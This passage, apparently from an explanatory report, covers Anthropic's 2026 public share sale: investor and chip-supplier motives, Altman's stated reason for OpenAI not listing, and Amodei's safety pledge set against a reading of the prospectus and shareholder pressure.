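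Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer at BFA Global Investors, gave a reason unrelated to safety. He suggested in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) that the market was shifting from paying for computing power at any cost to paying for what it produces, and he expected Anthropic to win a large share of the profits. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Several of them sell chips or computing power, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so these suppliers had a reason to support a customer's finances whatever they thought of its warnings.

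Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of questions about safety, according to Kommersant. On the day of Anthropic's sale, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz, however, had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If Amodei keeps his promise and a model is late, the shares will probably fall, and shareholders who object will have little choice but to sell.
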